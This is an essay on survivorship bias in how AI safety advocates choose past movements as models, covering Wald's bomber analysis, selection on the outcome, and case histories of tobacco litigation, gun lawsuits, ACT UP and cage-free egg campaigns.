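# Survivorship Bias in Choosing Past Movements as Models for AI Advocacy

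## What goes wrong when strategists study only movements that won?

AI safety advocacy is the organised effort to get governments or companies to slow, restrict or regulate the development of advanced AI because of its risks. Advocates lobby legislators, write open letters, brief journalists and sometimes protest outside the offices of AI companies. They face choices that no experiment can settle in time, such as whether to court ministers or embarrass them, and whether to ask for a moratorium (a temporary halt) or for reporting rules. The field is young and has few finished campaigns to learn from, so advocates borrow from older movements. The usual models include tobacco control, the AIDS activists of ACT UP, and the campaigns that pushed food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens.

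The movements that strategists take as models got much of what they asked for, which is a large part of why people remember them. Strategists seldom study the campaigns that marched and lobbied in much the same way and got nowhere. This risks survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions only from cases that passed a selection. A movement passes by lasting long enough, and winning clearly enough, to become a model.

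*Why you can justify almost anything using historical social movements*, a post for readers in the effective altruism community, suggests that people pick the cases that confirm what they already believe. They leave out the ones where their favourite strategy failed, such as democracy protests that ended in a more authoritarian regime. Survivorship bias doesn't require this kind of motivated choice, because even a strategist with no favourite strategy can fall into it by reading the books that happen to exist.

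### Wald and the missing planes

The standard illustration comes from the Second World War, when the mathematician Abraham Wald belonged to the Statistical Research Group, a Columbia University team that worked on problems for the American military. In the popular version, officers noticed that returning bombers had most of their bullet holes in the fuselage and few around the engines, and proposed to armour the fuselage. Wald told them to armour the engines, because planes hit there had not come back.

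Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found little evidence for the dramatic parts of the story. Wald's surviving memoranda contain no advice about armour. A later note by W. Allen Wallis, whose memoir is the main source on Wald's group, supports the core of the story. Wallis wrote that the military leaned towards protecting the parts with the most hits on returning planes. Wald reasoned that hits on the vulnerable parts would be rarer on those planes, because fewer planes hit there got home.

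The memoranda are more useful than the legend because in them Wald worked out what one would need to know to correct the error. The Center for Naval Analyses reprinted them as Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980). In one hypothetical mission, 400 planes set out and 359 return with a total of 202 hits. The fuselage has 78 hits and the two engines only 39, though the engines make up 26.9% of the plane's surface. If hits landed in proportion to area and no part were deadlier than another, the returning planes would have about 54 hits on the engines.

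Wald used that shortfall to estimate how often a hit on each part downs a plane. From the numbers of planes that returned with one, two, three and four hits, he first estimated that a plane survives a single hit, wherever it lands, 85% of the time. He then multiplied 85% by each part's share of the hits on returning planes and divided by its share of the surface. Engines took 19.3% of the hits and made up 26.9% of the surface, which gives a 61% chance of surviving an engine hit. The same calculation gives 95% for the fuselage. An engine hit therefore downs the plane 39% of the time, and a fuselage hit 5% of the time.

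To estimate how often planes survive a hit to a given part, one divides the hits to that part on returning planes by the hits to that part on all planes. The second number can't be found from the returning planes alone. Wald illustrated this with a plane of two parts, where every hit on the returning planes is on the first part. Enemy fire may never strike the second part, or every hit there may bring the plane down. The returning planes would look the same in either case. To tell the two apart, Wald needed evidence from outside the sample, such as where hits land when gunners fire dummy bullets at a plane.

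### Selecting on the outcome

In the aircraft case the enemy did the selecting, but in social science researchers often do it themselves, by choosing cases because they share the result that needs explaining. This is called selecting on the outcome or, more commonly, selecting on the dependent variable. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (1990), the political scientist Barbara Geddes explains why it fails. Suppose countries A and B grew fast and countries C to G did not. Anyone who explains the difference by some factor X is claiming both that A and B have X and that C to G have less of it. A study of only A and B can check only the first claim.

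Her first test case was the theory that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Scholars who wanted to know why some poor countries had grown so quickly usually studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, whose governments had all kept tight control over labour in their years of fastest growth. Many concluded that this control had contributed to the growth. Some argued that a country moving into heavier industry has to hold down consumption, some that docile unions attract foreign investors, and others that exporters need cheap and disciplined skilled workers.

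Geddes tested the theory on the countries it ought to cover. She included Taiwan and every developing country in the World Bank's data, except rich oil exporters, communist states, very small countries and those that had spent more than a third of the period in civil war. She scored each country's labour repression from one to four, mostly using the US State Department's human rights reports, and compared the scores with growth in income per head from 1960 to 1982. Countries with more repression grew slightly more slowly on average, and the repression score accounted for only 7% of the variation in growth. Governments repressed labour as often in the slow-growing countries as in the fast-growing ones.

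She also ran the test on East Asia alone, and there repression did go with growth, accounting for 56% of the variation. Choosing countries by region had nearly the same effect as choosing them for fast growth, because East Asian economies grew by 5.2% a year on average, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa. A strategist who takes every example from one country in one reforming decade may likewise be selecting for success without noticing.

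Geddes did not claim to have refuted the theory. Her test had two variables, and she acknowledged that controlling for other influences might restore the link. Still, it is a little alarming that scholars had produced so many respectable explanations for a pattern that disappeared once slow-growing countries were included. Anyone who has decided that a tactic brought ACT UP its success can likewise find a plausible account of how it worked.

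### Two invented examples

The numbers in both of the following examples are invented.

In a hypothetical set of 200 campaigns, 160 hold mass rallies and 40 do not. Ten per cent of each group win, which makes 16 winners with rallies and 4 without. A historian who studies only the 20 winners will find rallies in 16 of them and could easily conclude that rallies work. But the rallies made no difference, and most winners held them only because most campaigns did.

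Wald's division gives the right answer here too. Rallies appear in 80% of the winning campaigns and in 80% of all campaigns, so the win rate for campaigns with rallies is 0.80 ÷ 0.80 × 10% (the overall win rate), or 10%. That rate would change if more or fewer of the losers had held rallies, even though the histories of the 20 winners would stay exactly the same. If 100 of the 200 campaigns had held rallies, campaigns with rallies would have won 16% of the time and campaigns without them 4%, which would be a strong point in favour of rallies. If 190 had held them, the rates would be about 8% and 40%, and rallies would look like a mistake.

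Studying only movements that won cannot show whether rallies are associated with winning. That requires comparing movements that won and lost, with and without rallies. Even this comparison shows only an association, since organisers who can fill a square may differ in other ways from those who cannot. It takes more work to establish the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the campaign (or here, without the rallies).

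In the second example, the tactic does win more often, but studying only the winners is still misleading. One hundred campaigns use a risky tactic and one hundred use a cautious one.

| | Won | Changed nothing | Set the cause back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky tactic | 15 | 40 | 45 |
| Cautious tactic | 10 | 85 | 5 |

The last column counts counterproductive campaigns, those that left their cause worse off than no campaign would have. A researcher who sees only the 25 winners finds 15 risky campaigns and 10 cautious ones, and recommends the risky tactic. She is right that the risky tactic wins more often, but she cannot see that risky campaigns were counterproductive three times as often as they won. If a counterproductive campaign harms the cause as much as a win helps it, a hundred risky campaigns leave the cause worse off by the equivalent of 30 wins, while a hundred cautious ones leave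 it better off by the equivalent of 5. The risky tactic is better only if a counterproductive campaign does less than an eighth as much harm as a win does good.

The comparison becomes more misleading if the 50 harmful campaigns are missing from the record altogether. The remaining 55 risky and 95 cautious campaigns have win rates of 27% and 11%, while the true rates were 15% and 10%. Strategists would see a large advantage for risky campaigns instead of a small one, and no sign of the harm.

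Jerker Denrell (2003), who studies organisations, described this effect among companies in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*. Managers learn from the firms they can observe, which are the ones left after a large fraction have failed. Books and the business press focus on the most successful of these survivors. Denrell showed that a risky practice may therefore seem linked to good performance even when the two are unrelated across all firms, including those that failed.

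Risk spreads results out in both directions, but only the worst results disappear from view. In an article on Denrell's work for Stanford's business school, Krakovsky (2004) explained that firms with risky strategies tend to finish very high or very low, while conservative firms tend to finish in the middle. Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies, where the speaker praised them for their persistence and for winning support from sceptics. Denrell thought that failing spectacularly would take the same qualities, since a founder who gives up early or persuades nobody cannot lose much money.

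The founder's case applies fairly well to campaigns. A group that sticks with an unpopular tactic and recruits thousands of people to it can do its cause more damage than a group that gives up after a month. But failed advocacy groups don't disappear as readily as failed firms. An unsuccessful firm closes or changes course, whereas an advocacy group can go on for decades without winning anything if its donors stay loyal. Denrell also pointed out that people judge decisions by their outcomes even when the failures are visible, calling a decision visionary when it turns out well and reckless when it turns out badly. People may judge campaigners who block a road the same way.

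### Three biases in the study of movements

Strategists mostly rely on cases that historians and sociologists have already chosen, so they inherit those scholars' choices. In the blog post *bias in social movement research*, Fabio Rojas names three tendencies in the field. Survivor bias is studying only movements that succeed in mobilising people, success bias is studying only movements that get what they want, and progressive bias is studying mostly movements of the left. He gives his impression rather than a count, and he names exceptions, including Rory McVeigh's work on right-wing populism.

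The distinction between mobilising and winning matters because a strategist can correct for success bias and still fall for survivor bias. To correct for success bias, she adds stalled campaigns, which mobilised people but did not get what they demanded. Her list still leaves out the groups that tried to mobilise people and failed. Suppose that one in ten attempts to build a mass movement succeeds in mobilising people, and that half of those go on to win. Her corrected list would show a success rate of 50%, but someone deciding today whether to try to build a mass movement would have a 5% chance of winning.

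Movements that never attracted a following are also hard to research because they leave few archives and no memoirs. Scholars tend to study what has left good records, a habit known as the streetlight effect. In one of the exceptions Rojas notes, Kathleen Blee partly avoided this problem by studying a random sample of movements in the Pittsburgh area, so neither fame nor victory determined her selection.

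Random sampling doesn't remove the bias when only survivors are left to sample, as Geddes illustrated with European states. Suppose every state that failed to adopt some military innovation in the sixteenth century lost its wars and became part of a neighbour. A scholar who randomly samples the states that existed in the eighteenth century will find the innovation in all of them. Without any states that lacked it for comparison, she will have no evidence that the innovation mattered, even though it determined which states survived. Similarly, a random sample of today's advocacy groups includes only survivors, so it can hide a factor on which survival depended. The missing cases in the rally example had the opposite effect, making a useless tactic look powerful.

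Progressive bias works differently, since a left-wing movement can lose like any other. Like region in the growth study, political leaning distorts the findings when it is correlated with the result. If left-wing movements had more sympathetic newspapers, say, or faced governments already inclined to agree with them, the success of their tactics may depend on those advantages. Rojas estimates that for every scholar like Ziad Munson, who studies groups opposed to abortion, five study groups that support abortion rights. The two sides have fought over the same question for decades, and it is hard to see how studying only one of them could show what works in that fight.

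### What the winners can still show

The history of successful movements is still useful. The political scientists Collier and Mahoney (1996) wrote *Insights and Pitfalls* partly because they worried that warnings about selection bias had gone too far. They agreed that scholars should choose their cases and comparisons more consciously, but thought that some of the arguments about it had confused more than they clarified. Ronald Rogowski, whom they cite, had pointed out that some of the most influential studies in comparative politics broke the rules on case selection and still produced valuable findings. For Collier and Mahoney, whether a sample is biased depends on the question. A set of winners is a bad sample for finding out whether rallies raise the odds of winning, but a good one for finding out what happened between the rally and the vote in the campaigns that won.

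Geddes considered studies of cases with the same outcome ideal for working out how that outcome comes about, and for finding plausible causes and anomalies that current theories cannot explain. But these studies cannot test the theories drawn from them. A close history of one victory can give a strategist a possible mechanism, for instance that a march frightened a handful of legislators in marginal seats. To learn whether marches usually frighten legislators or usually harden their positions, the strategist also needs to study marches that failed.

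Winners are the right cases for testing one kind of claim, that something is necessary for winning, because only a campaign that won without it can disprove the claim. In the first invented example, the four campaigns that won without rallies show that rallies are not necessary. If every known winner had some feature, that feature may be necessary.

A feature shared by winning movements is only a possible cause of their success, and often a trivial one. According to Krakovsky, Denrell tells his students that all successful executives brush their teeth. A shared feature becomes interesting when a good number of losing movements lacked it, and strategists have to study the losers to find that out.

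Geddes also re-tested Theda Skocpol's argument, drawn from the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, that defeat in war or other pressure from foreign states contributed to virtually all outbreaks of revolutionary crisis. Geddes looked at nine Latin American countries that had the social structure Skocpol's theory requires, and counted lost wars that had brought invasion or loss of territory. Seven such defeats were not followed by a revolution within twenty years. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without such a defeat. Only Bolivia fitted the theory, with a defeat in 1935 and a revolution by 1952.

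The seven defeats cast doubt on Skocpol's theory, because a foreign threat that severe should have led to revolution in countries with that social structure. Mexico and Nicaragua do not count against the theory. Geddes set a stricter standard of threat than Skocpol did, so both countries may have faced enough foreign pressure without losing a war, and she conceded that they might fit the theory under a different measure. But she argued that any standard loose enough to count them as threatened would also count dozens of other years in which countries were threatened and no revolution followed.

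The same trade-off applies to the lessons campaigners draw. If they define "public support" loosely enough for every winning movement to have had it, most losing movements will have had it too.

Comparing winners only with one another can have the opposite effect, making a cause look less important than it is. Collier and Mahoney illustrated this with a made-up set of governments, each scored for its performance and its citizens' civic spirit. Over the full set, performance rises by 0.77 points for each point of civic spirit. Among only the governments that score 120 or more out of 200 for performance, the slope falls to 0.18. A government with little civic spirit can reach 120 only if something else, such as money or luck, has raised its performance. The remaining governments with little civic spirit all had such help, so civic spirit seems to matter much less than it does. When there is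 more than one explanatory factor, selecting only winners often still makes a cause look weaker, but not always.

Studying only winners can make a factor look more or less important than it is, depending on how the researcher compares them. If she lists what the winners have in common, she will credit features that the losers also had. If she ranks the winners by how much they won and looks for what separates the top from the bottom, she will tend to underrate the features that helped them all win. A tactic that still correlates with the size of the victory among winners may well matter more than it appears to.

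Denrell once asked some experts in business "best practices" whether they had looked at failures as well as successes. They said they had not, because they were interested in success. Collier and Mahoney make a similar point with two high-performing governments from their example, one near the bottom of that group and one near the top. A specialist interested only in good government, who compares only good governments, will conclude that civic spirit explains little of the gap between the two. When the badly run governments are included, civic spirit explains a good deal of that gap.

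## Which winning movements do AI advocates copy, and what do they leave out?

AI advocates adopted tobacco control, ACT UP and the cage-free campaigns as models in different ways. Lawyers and policy researchers cite tobacco control openly. Campaigners who had worked in animal advocacy brought the cage-free model with them when they moved to AI. ACT UP is mostly an implied model. Activists in other causes often cite it, but AI protesters, who use some of its methods, usually name other influences when they explain their tactics.

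*Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a November 2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how some campaigners draw on earlier movements. Joseph Miller, who leads the campaign group PauseAI UK, pointed to the British abolitionists, who he said changed the public's mind very quickly. Michael Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, had Gandhi's fasts in mind. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US began his career in environmental policy and learned from climate campaigning not to trust industry. In 2023, the writer Erik Hoel told AI safety advocates to copy what worked for climate activists, which he summed up as "panic, lobbying, and outrage". Stop AI, a group that favours civil disobedience, claims on its website that non-violent movements "can meet their goals quickly" when enough people cooperate, according to UnHerd's *Inside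 the AI Resistance* (2026).

Abolition is an odd example of a fast movement. Transformer notes that twenty years passed between the founding of the abolition committee in 1787 and the act that ended the slave trade, and full abolition took about three decades more. Miller may be right about public opinion, but abolition may be too slow a model for people who expect AI to match human abilities within a few years.

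### Özden's argument

In a 2025 post about advocacy groups in general, James Özden, who founded the research group Social Change Lab, warned against drawing on historical movements while leaving out a favourite strategy's failures. He noted that groups with incompatible strategies all cite history. Groups that favour disruption cite ACT UP and the Freedom Riders, who rode buses through the American South to defy segregation, while those that favour patient organising cite Ella Baker, the NAACP and the farm workers' leader Cesar Chavez. Groups that favour insider tactics cite the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights and its part in the civil rights acts of 1960 and 1964, and those that favour citizen participation cite the assembly that preceded Ireland's vote to lift its abortion ban.

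Three of his four strategies draw on the American civil rights movement. The movement used all of them at once, so its victory can't show which one was responsible, or whether any would have worked without the others. Strategists who cite the movement to show that one strategy works usually leave out the people who were using other strategies in the same years.

Özden concluded that nobody knows the most effective strategy for almost any social issue at a given moment, and that context probably matters more than lessons from earlier movements. He still wanted advocates to study history, but methodically and with a focus on the movements most relevant to their issue. He thought a literature review with criteria for evidence set in advance would be less open to cherry-picking.

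His examples don't fully support his conclusion, because a list of one famous winner per strategy doesn't show how often each strategy wins. He was also writing from inside the debate. Transformer quotes a Social Change Lab report from the same year that found most AI advocacy had relied on insiders and suggested that social movements "may be particularly well-suited to respond". That may be true, but by his own argument, it needs more than a few examples to support it.

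### Tobacco control and the lawsuits against gun makers

Some writers on AI use tobacco mainly as a warning about companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) asks readers to guess which quotations came from recent commentators on AI regulation and which from people who manufactured doubt for the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the tobacco case to show why companies should be open about their internal research and risk assessments. Litigation revealed what the tobacco companies knew, but only after devastating harm to public health.

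*Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a University of Edinburgh project on corporate influence that recommends borrowing measures from the movements against tobacco, drug and oil companies, such as binding rules for dealings between government and industry. Tech Policy Press' *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma and Oil Tactics* reassures readers that the United States has reined in powerful industries before, through legislation, litigation and public accountability.

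Lawsuits get the most attention. Psychiatric Times' *New Addiction Lawsuits May Be Best Bet to Tame Big AI* compares AI companies with Big Tobacco and argues that litigation could create pressure for national regulation whatever the verdicts. By June 2026 the comparison had reached headlines such as *The Lawsuits That Could Give AI Its 'Big Tobacco' Moment* (2026), a notice by the think tank ITIF of a Politico story about suits that treat chatbots as "dangerous products".

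The most developed proposal is *Why We Need a 'Truth Campaign' for the AI Era*, in which two former Federal Trade Commission attorneys, Laroia and Slaiman (2026), take the anti-smoking Truth campaign as their model. In March 2026, a California jury awarded $6 million to a young plaintiff who had sued Meta and YouTube over the design of their platforms, and a New Mexico jury imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta. More verdicts and settlements may follow, and Laroia and Slaiman want a share of the money to pay for public education about AI. They worry that states will put the money into their general budgets instead, as happened with the $5 billion that Facebook paid in 2019.

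Much of the tobacco money also went to things other than prevention. The 1998 settlement paid for the Truth campaign, but the states could spend their own, far larger payments as they liked, and in recent years they have put only around 3% of their income from the settlement and tobacco taxes into prevention. Anyone who copies the settlement would first need to change the terms that gave states this freedom.

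The campaign against smoking took 45 years to get from an official warning to federal regulation. In 1964 the US Surgeon General, the government's leading spokesman on public health, published a report that named smoking as a cause of lung cancer. Congress required warning labels the next year, and cigarette advertising on television and radio ended in 1971. Through the 1970s and 1980s, campaigners won state and local limits on smoking in public places. A 1986 Surgeon General's report found that secondhand smoke causes disease in non-smokers.

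From the 1950s to the early 1990s, smokers and their families brought hundreds of suits against tobacco companies, which paid almost nothing, largely because juries thought smokers had chosen the risk. A strategist who surveyed the anti-smoking movement's tactics in 1993 would have put lawsuits among the failures. In 1994 Mississippi sued for what it had spent treating poor patients with smoking-related illness, so the companies could not argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. Other states joined in, and leaked documents showed how much the companies had known about the dangers of smoking. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general.

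*The forgotten politics of “big tobacco”*, an essay in Slow Boring, a newsletter on American politics, explains that the settlement could restrict advertising more easily than legislators could, because the Constitution protects speech but companies can agree to restrictions. Federal law came more slowly. The Clinton administration told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate tobacco in 1996 and lost in court, and the Bush administration threatened to veto a bill in 2008. The Senate passed the law by 79 votes to 17 in 2009, after a landslide had given Democrats large majorities. By then the industry had lost so much influence that few voters noticed.

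In that essay's account, local smoking bans mattered more than the fights over advertising. New York City banned smoking in nearly all bars and restaurants in 2002, which was radical at the time. There was little electoral backlash, and most states followed. Most people don't smoke and dislike the smell, but bars had catered to smokers because smokers cared more. The official purpose of the bans was to protect bystanders' health. Relatively few of the lives saved were bystanders', but the harm to bystanders made the bans politically viable, and the bans made smoking inconvenient for smokers.

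Slow Boring argues that Michael Bloomberg, the mayor behind New York's smoking ban, made much less progress against large sodas and trans fats because nobody suffers from sitting near a person with a large soda. The courts did strike down his limit on soda sizes. But New York banned trans fats from restaurants in 2006, and in 2015 the FDA moved to take them out of the national food supply. Trans fats harmed only the people who ate them, but diners couldn't see them, and manufacturers had substitutes that customers hardly noticed. So harm to bystanders helps, but campaigns can win without it if the change places little burden on the public.

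Gun-control advocates tried the tobacco method against an industry where several of these conditions were missing. In October 1998, a few weeks before the tobacco settlement, New Orleans sued the gun makers with the help of lawyers who had fought the tobacco companies. About thirty other cities and counties brought similar suits. Like the states in the tobacco litigation, they wanted to recover public spending, in this case on policing and treating gun violence. They argued that the companies had left out safety devices and supplied dealers who armed criminals.

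The cities' lawsuits against gun makers briefly seemed to work. In March 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed to fit its guns with locks and impose rules on its dealers in return for relief from the suits. Gun owners boycotted the company, its sales collapsed, and its British owner sold it the next year at a large loss. No other big manufacturer signed the agreement. Judges threw out most of the cities' cases, and states passed laws forbidding such suits. In 2005 Congress gave gun makers and dealers broad immunity from claims over crimes that other people commit with their products.

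The suits arguably left gun control worse off in the courts than if nobody had filed them, because gun makers gained a federal protection they had not had in 1998. The 2005 law that protects them has exceptions, so the failure wasn't complete. In 2022, families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School won $73 million from the insurers of the rifle maker Remington by arguing that its marketing had broken state law. But the Supreme Court relied on the immunity in 2025 when it stopped a suit by the government of Mexico.

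The two campaigns differed in nearly every condition that had helped against tobacco:

| | Tobacco control | Gun control |
|---|---|---|
| Official science | The Surgeon General's report opened the campaign in 1964 | In 1996 Congress barred the federal disease agency from using injury-prevention money to promote gun control, and research shrank |
| Local rules | Cities could pass smoking bans, and other cities copied them | More than forty states stop cities from making most of their own gun rules |
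| The companies | A few very rich ones, able to pay for a national settlement | Many smaller ones, exposed to boycott by their own customers |
| The users | Many wanted to quit, and few voted on the issue | Many see ownership as a right, and they organise and vote on it |

Because the two cases differ in at least four ways, nobody can say which difference decided the result. But suing an industry "as we sued tobacco" has produced at least one famous win and one expensive loss. Laroia and Slaiman support their proposal with the settlements over tobacco, opioids, mortgages and Volkswagen's emissions, all of which ended in large payments, but they do not mention the gun suits. The lawyers now suing chatbot companies over defective design might learn more from the gun suits than from the tobacco cases, since the cities also argued that the product's design was at fault, and their opponents responded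 by going to the legislature.

### ACT UP and the groups that followed it

ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, formed in New York in March 1987, the same month the FDA approved the first AIDS drug. *ACT-UP* (2021), a Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post, recommends the group to contemporary activists as a "super important precedent", though its author had not yet read Sarah Schulman's long history of it. *HIV/AIDS treatment regulation*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, applies the model to technology, presenting AIDS activism as an example for communities that want a say in how governments regulate advanced nuclear reactors.

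The AIDS activist group ACT UP is famous for its protests, but one of its committees also taught itself how drug trials and drug approval worked. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, and police arrested about 170 of them. The protesters wanted the agency to approve drugs faster, to stop giving placebos to dying patients and to let patients outside the trials take experimental drugs. In 1989 Anthony Fauci, who ran the federal institute responsible for most AIDS research, endorsed the last demand under the name "parallel track". After a large protest at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1990, activists gained seats on research committees. In 1992 the FDA adopted rules for accelerated approval, which let it approve a drug on early signs of benefit, such as higher immune cell counts.

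The Forge, a magazine for organisers, credits these wins to an "inside/outside strategy". The protests gave officials a reason to meet the activists, who had studied the subject and so arrived with requests that officials could act on.

Conditions also favored ACT UP. The FDA could change its own rules without a vote in Congress, and the experimental drugs already existed, so officials could grant access to them. Drug companies wanted faster approval, as did the Reagan administration, which wanted less regulation of business in general. The FDA had begun to widen access before the protests peaked. In May 1987, when ACT UP was two months old, the agency issued a rule that let doctors treat seriously ill patients with unapproved drugs. It applied the rule grudgingly, and by July 1988 it had approved only one out of four requests connected with AIDS. So ACT UP probably sped up and widened a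 change that the agency had already started. That may still have saved a great many lives, but it is easier than forcing an institution to reverse itself.

Some ACT UP members got less from the same protests. The federal definition of AIDS left out illnesses common in women with HIV, so many sick women did not count as AIDS patients and could not get benefits. According to the essay quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money, the men who had led the protest at the NIH later met cordially with officials whom the women were still protesting against. The government did not widen the definition until 1993. The men had asked for something that officials and drug companies already partly wanted, while the women were asking officials to admit a mistake and extend benefits to more people.

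Later patient groups have found it easier to copy ACT UP's disruption than its results. Inspired by ACT UP, people with myalgic encephalomyelitis, also known as chronic fatigue syndrome, have held protests since 2016 in which rows of empty shoes stand for patients too ill to attend. They specifically asked for more research money from the NIH. Protests can hurry officials who are holding something back, but researchers had no promising drug waiting for approval and did not know what caused the illness. Federal research funding stayed at around $15 million a year, and by 2025 the FDA had still approved no drug for the condition.

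In other cases the borrowed tactics worked, but the outcome was doubtful. Patients with ALS, a fatal nerve disease, pressed the FDA to approve a drug called Relyvrio on the evidence of one small trial. The agency agreed in 2022, after its outside advisers had first voted against the drug. A larger trial then found no benefit, and the company withdrew the drug in 2024. The campaign would still count as a victory if judged only by whether its demand was granted. In The Nation (2023), a veteran of ACT UP wrote that it pained him to see patient groups distort what his generation had fought for, sometimes in collusion with drug companies, in ways he thought could dismantle the FDA.

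Disruption can fall short even when activists ask a capable authority for something definite. In 2021, Insulate Britain's members blocked major roads and demanded that the government pay to insulate the country's social housing by 2025, which the government had the power to do. The group later said its direct action had failed to achieve its goals, although Transformer reports that researchers at Social Change Lab credit the protests with raising the profile of insulation and helping moderate groups win policy changes. Cost probably helps explain why the demand failed, since the FDA could change its rules for almost nothing, while insulating millions of homes would have cost billions of pounds.

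AI protesters have made requests that are harder to grant than any of these. Stop AI wants a permanent, binding international ban on developing artificial general intelligence, according to UnHerd. The demand is clear, but no official could grant it the way the FDA granted access to experimental drugs. Several governments would have to agree to the ban and then enforce it on companies with a great deal to lose.

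### Cage-free eggs and a harder request

Animal campaigning has influenced AI advocacy through particular people, such as Tyler Johnston, who worked in animal advocacy before founding the AI watchdog group The Midas Project. In 2024 he announced the group's first campaign, against Cognition, a start-up that sells an AI system for writing software. Readers asked why he had not picked one of the large AI developers. He answered that animal groups had started by persuading local restaurants to stop serving foie gras and had worked up to McDonald's and its eggs. Cognition looked small enough that it would have to respond to a campaign.

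Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US and used to work on animal welfare, said in 2023 that several people had told her they wanted to build "a Humane League for AI", after the American group that led many of the cage-free campaigns. They imagined polite corporate campaigns as an alternative to her protests, but this left out the parts of the model they didn't like. Elmore pointed out that The Humane League holds protests. It also works alongside more confrontational groups such as Direct Action Everywhere, whose members enter farms at night, film the animals and carry some of them out. Companies may settle with The Humane League partly to avoid these groups.

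Cage-free campaigners used undercover films to show shoppers hens in cages too small for them to spread their wings. They then asked companies for one thing, to stop buying eggs from caged hens by a certain date. They usually began with private talks, and if a company refused, they held protests and ran advertisements against the brand. They started with universities and catering firms before they took on well-known companies. In September 2015 McDonald's promised to go cage-free in the United States and Canada within ten years, and over the next year or so most of the large American grocers and restaurant chains made similar promises. Each pledge made the next one easier to get, because a company that agreed could expect its rivals to face the same cost. Voters and legislators in several states then banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, which turned some of the promises into law.

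The request that restaurant chains switch to cage-free eggs was unusually easy to grant. Eggs are a small part of most restaurants' costs, cage-free farms already existed, and a deadline ten years away left the expense to later managers. The chains were also vulnerable to the threat of bad publicity because they depend on their reputation with the public.

That last condition came up when Johnston proposed copying the method. A sceptical reader thought that AI companies would care less about their public image than about losing staff or facing regulation, so campaigns should target employees, investors and officials. The reader also doubted that pressure works on a company that sells mainly to other businesses. Johnston replied that catering firms, which sell to hospitals and universities, had been among the animal groups' best targets, and that campaigners had won 586 pledges from food manufacturers.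 The reader conceded this second point. The first objection still stands, and the cage-free campaigns don't resolve it because nearly all their targets were food companies.

Campaigners have also collected promises faster than companies have kept them. The Humane League's *Case study farm animal welfare movements* reports that more than 3,000 brands have made some commitment to treat animals better. By campaigners' tallies in the mid-2020s, companies had fulfilled about nine in ten of the cage-free pledges that had come due. Yet at the end of 2024 only about 40% of American laying hens lived outside cages, up from well under 10% before the big campaigns. Meeting every pledge would have required well over half.

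Both figures can be right. The tally counts companies, so a small café chain weighs as much as a supermarket that buys billions of eggs. It also counts only pledges that are already due, and the keenest companies tended to set the earliest dates. Many of the largest American buyers had chosen 2025, so they were missing from the earlier counts. The tally therefore has its own survivorship bias, because the pledges most likely to fail entered it last. Kroger, one of the biggest American grocers, for example, gave up its 2025 target in advance and aimed for about 70% by 2030. *Articles by PJ Nyman* reports that the Canadian grocer Sobeys was weeks away from breaking its decade-old promise when protesters in ten cities demanded a plan.

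The Better Chicken Commitment is the closest thing to a controlled comparison for any of the three models. Many of the same groups, including The Humane League, launched it from about 2017 and used much the same methods on many of the same companies. This time the campaign concerned chickens raised for meat and combined several requests. Companies that sign promise to buy slower-growing breeds, give the birds more space, litter, better light and things to peck at, use a less painful method of slaughter, and allow outside audits.

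More than 200 American companies signed the Better Chicken Commitment, most with a deadline of 2024. When the deadline passed, almost none could show that they had met the whole commitment, and slower-growing breeds still made up a tiny part of American production. The breed requirement costs the most because slower-growing birds eat for longer and delay the next flock, which raises the cost of a chicken restaurant's main product. Europe has done somewhat better. For example, the British grocers Marks & Spencer and Waitrose have moved their own fresh chicken to slower-growing birds. In an interview on the animal advocacy podcast *How I Learned to Love Shrimp*, one campaigner discusses a breakthrough for chickens in Norway and whether groups should now seek new commitments or make companies carry out the old ones.

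The groups had more money, experience and allies in 2017 than when they began campaigning on eggs, so a lack of skill is a poor explanation for the difference. The size of the request explains it better, though timing may have contributed, since companies had learned by then that a pledge could become expensive. A strategist who looked only at eggs would credit the method with a success that depended heavily on a cheap request. Counting signatures would not reveal this either, because the chicken campaign did well on signatures.

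Some people in animal advocacy already describe their record this way. In another episode of the podcast, a speaker says that most tactics in most movements fail by default, and that the animal movement was "incredibly lucky" to discover corporate campaigns and to have advocates who could use them so skilfully. The speaker hopes the movement will find other approaches as good, but doesn't expect more money for local groups to be enough.

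## How often do campaigns succeed when the failures are counted?

The animal advocate's claim that most tactics in most movements fail by default was an impression. Checking it requires a base rate, the share of all comparable campaigns, including failures, that reached their goal. Few researchers have tried to calculate one, because they would have to list campaigns before looking at how each ended, then find out what happened to the obscure ones. The closest attempts found success rates ranging from one in twenty to more than nine in ten, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

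### Gamson's 53 groups

For *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson drew a random sample from several hundred American groups that had challenged a powerful opponent between 1800 and 1945. He studied 53 groups, many of them trade unions, and scored each on two measures. A group won acceptance if its opponent came to treat it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent. It won new advantages if those people got most or all of what the group was asking for, during the campaign or in its aftermath. Combining the two measures gives four outcomes:

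| Gamson's name for the outcome | Acceptance | New advantages | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | Yes | Yes | 20 |
| Pre-emption | No | Yes | 6 |
| Co-optation | Yes | No | 5 |
| Collapse | No | No | 22 |

The sociologist Abigail Fuller puts Gamson's success rate at 49%, the share of groups that won new advantages. A textbook chapter, *The Outcomes of Social Movements*, gives 58%, the share that won new advantages, acceptance or both. Only 38% won both. These figures all describe the same 53 groups, and they are much higher than "most fail by default" would suggest. But Gamson found his groups in the work of historians, so a group that gave up after a couple of meetings had little chance of being included.

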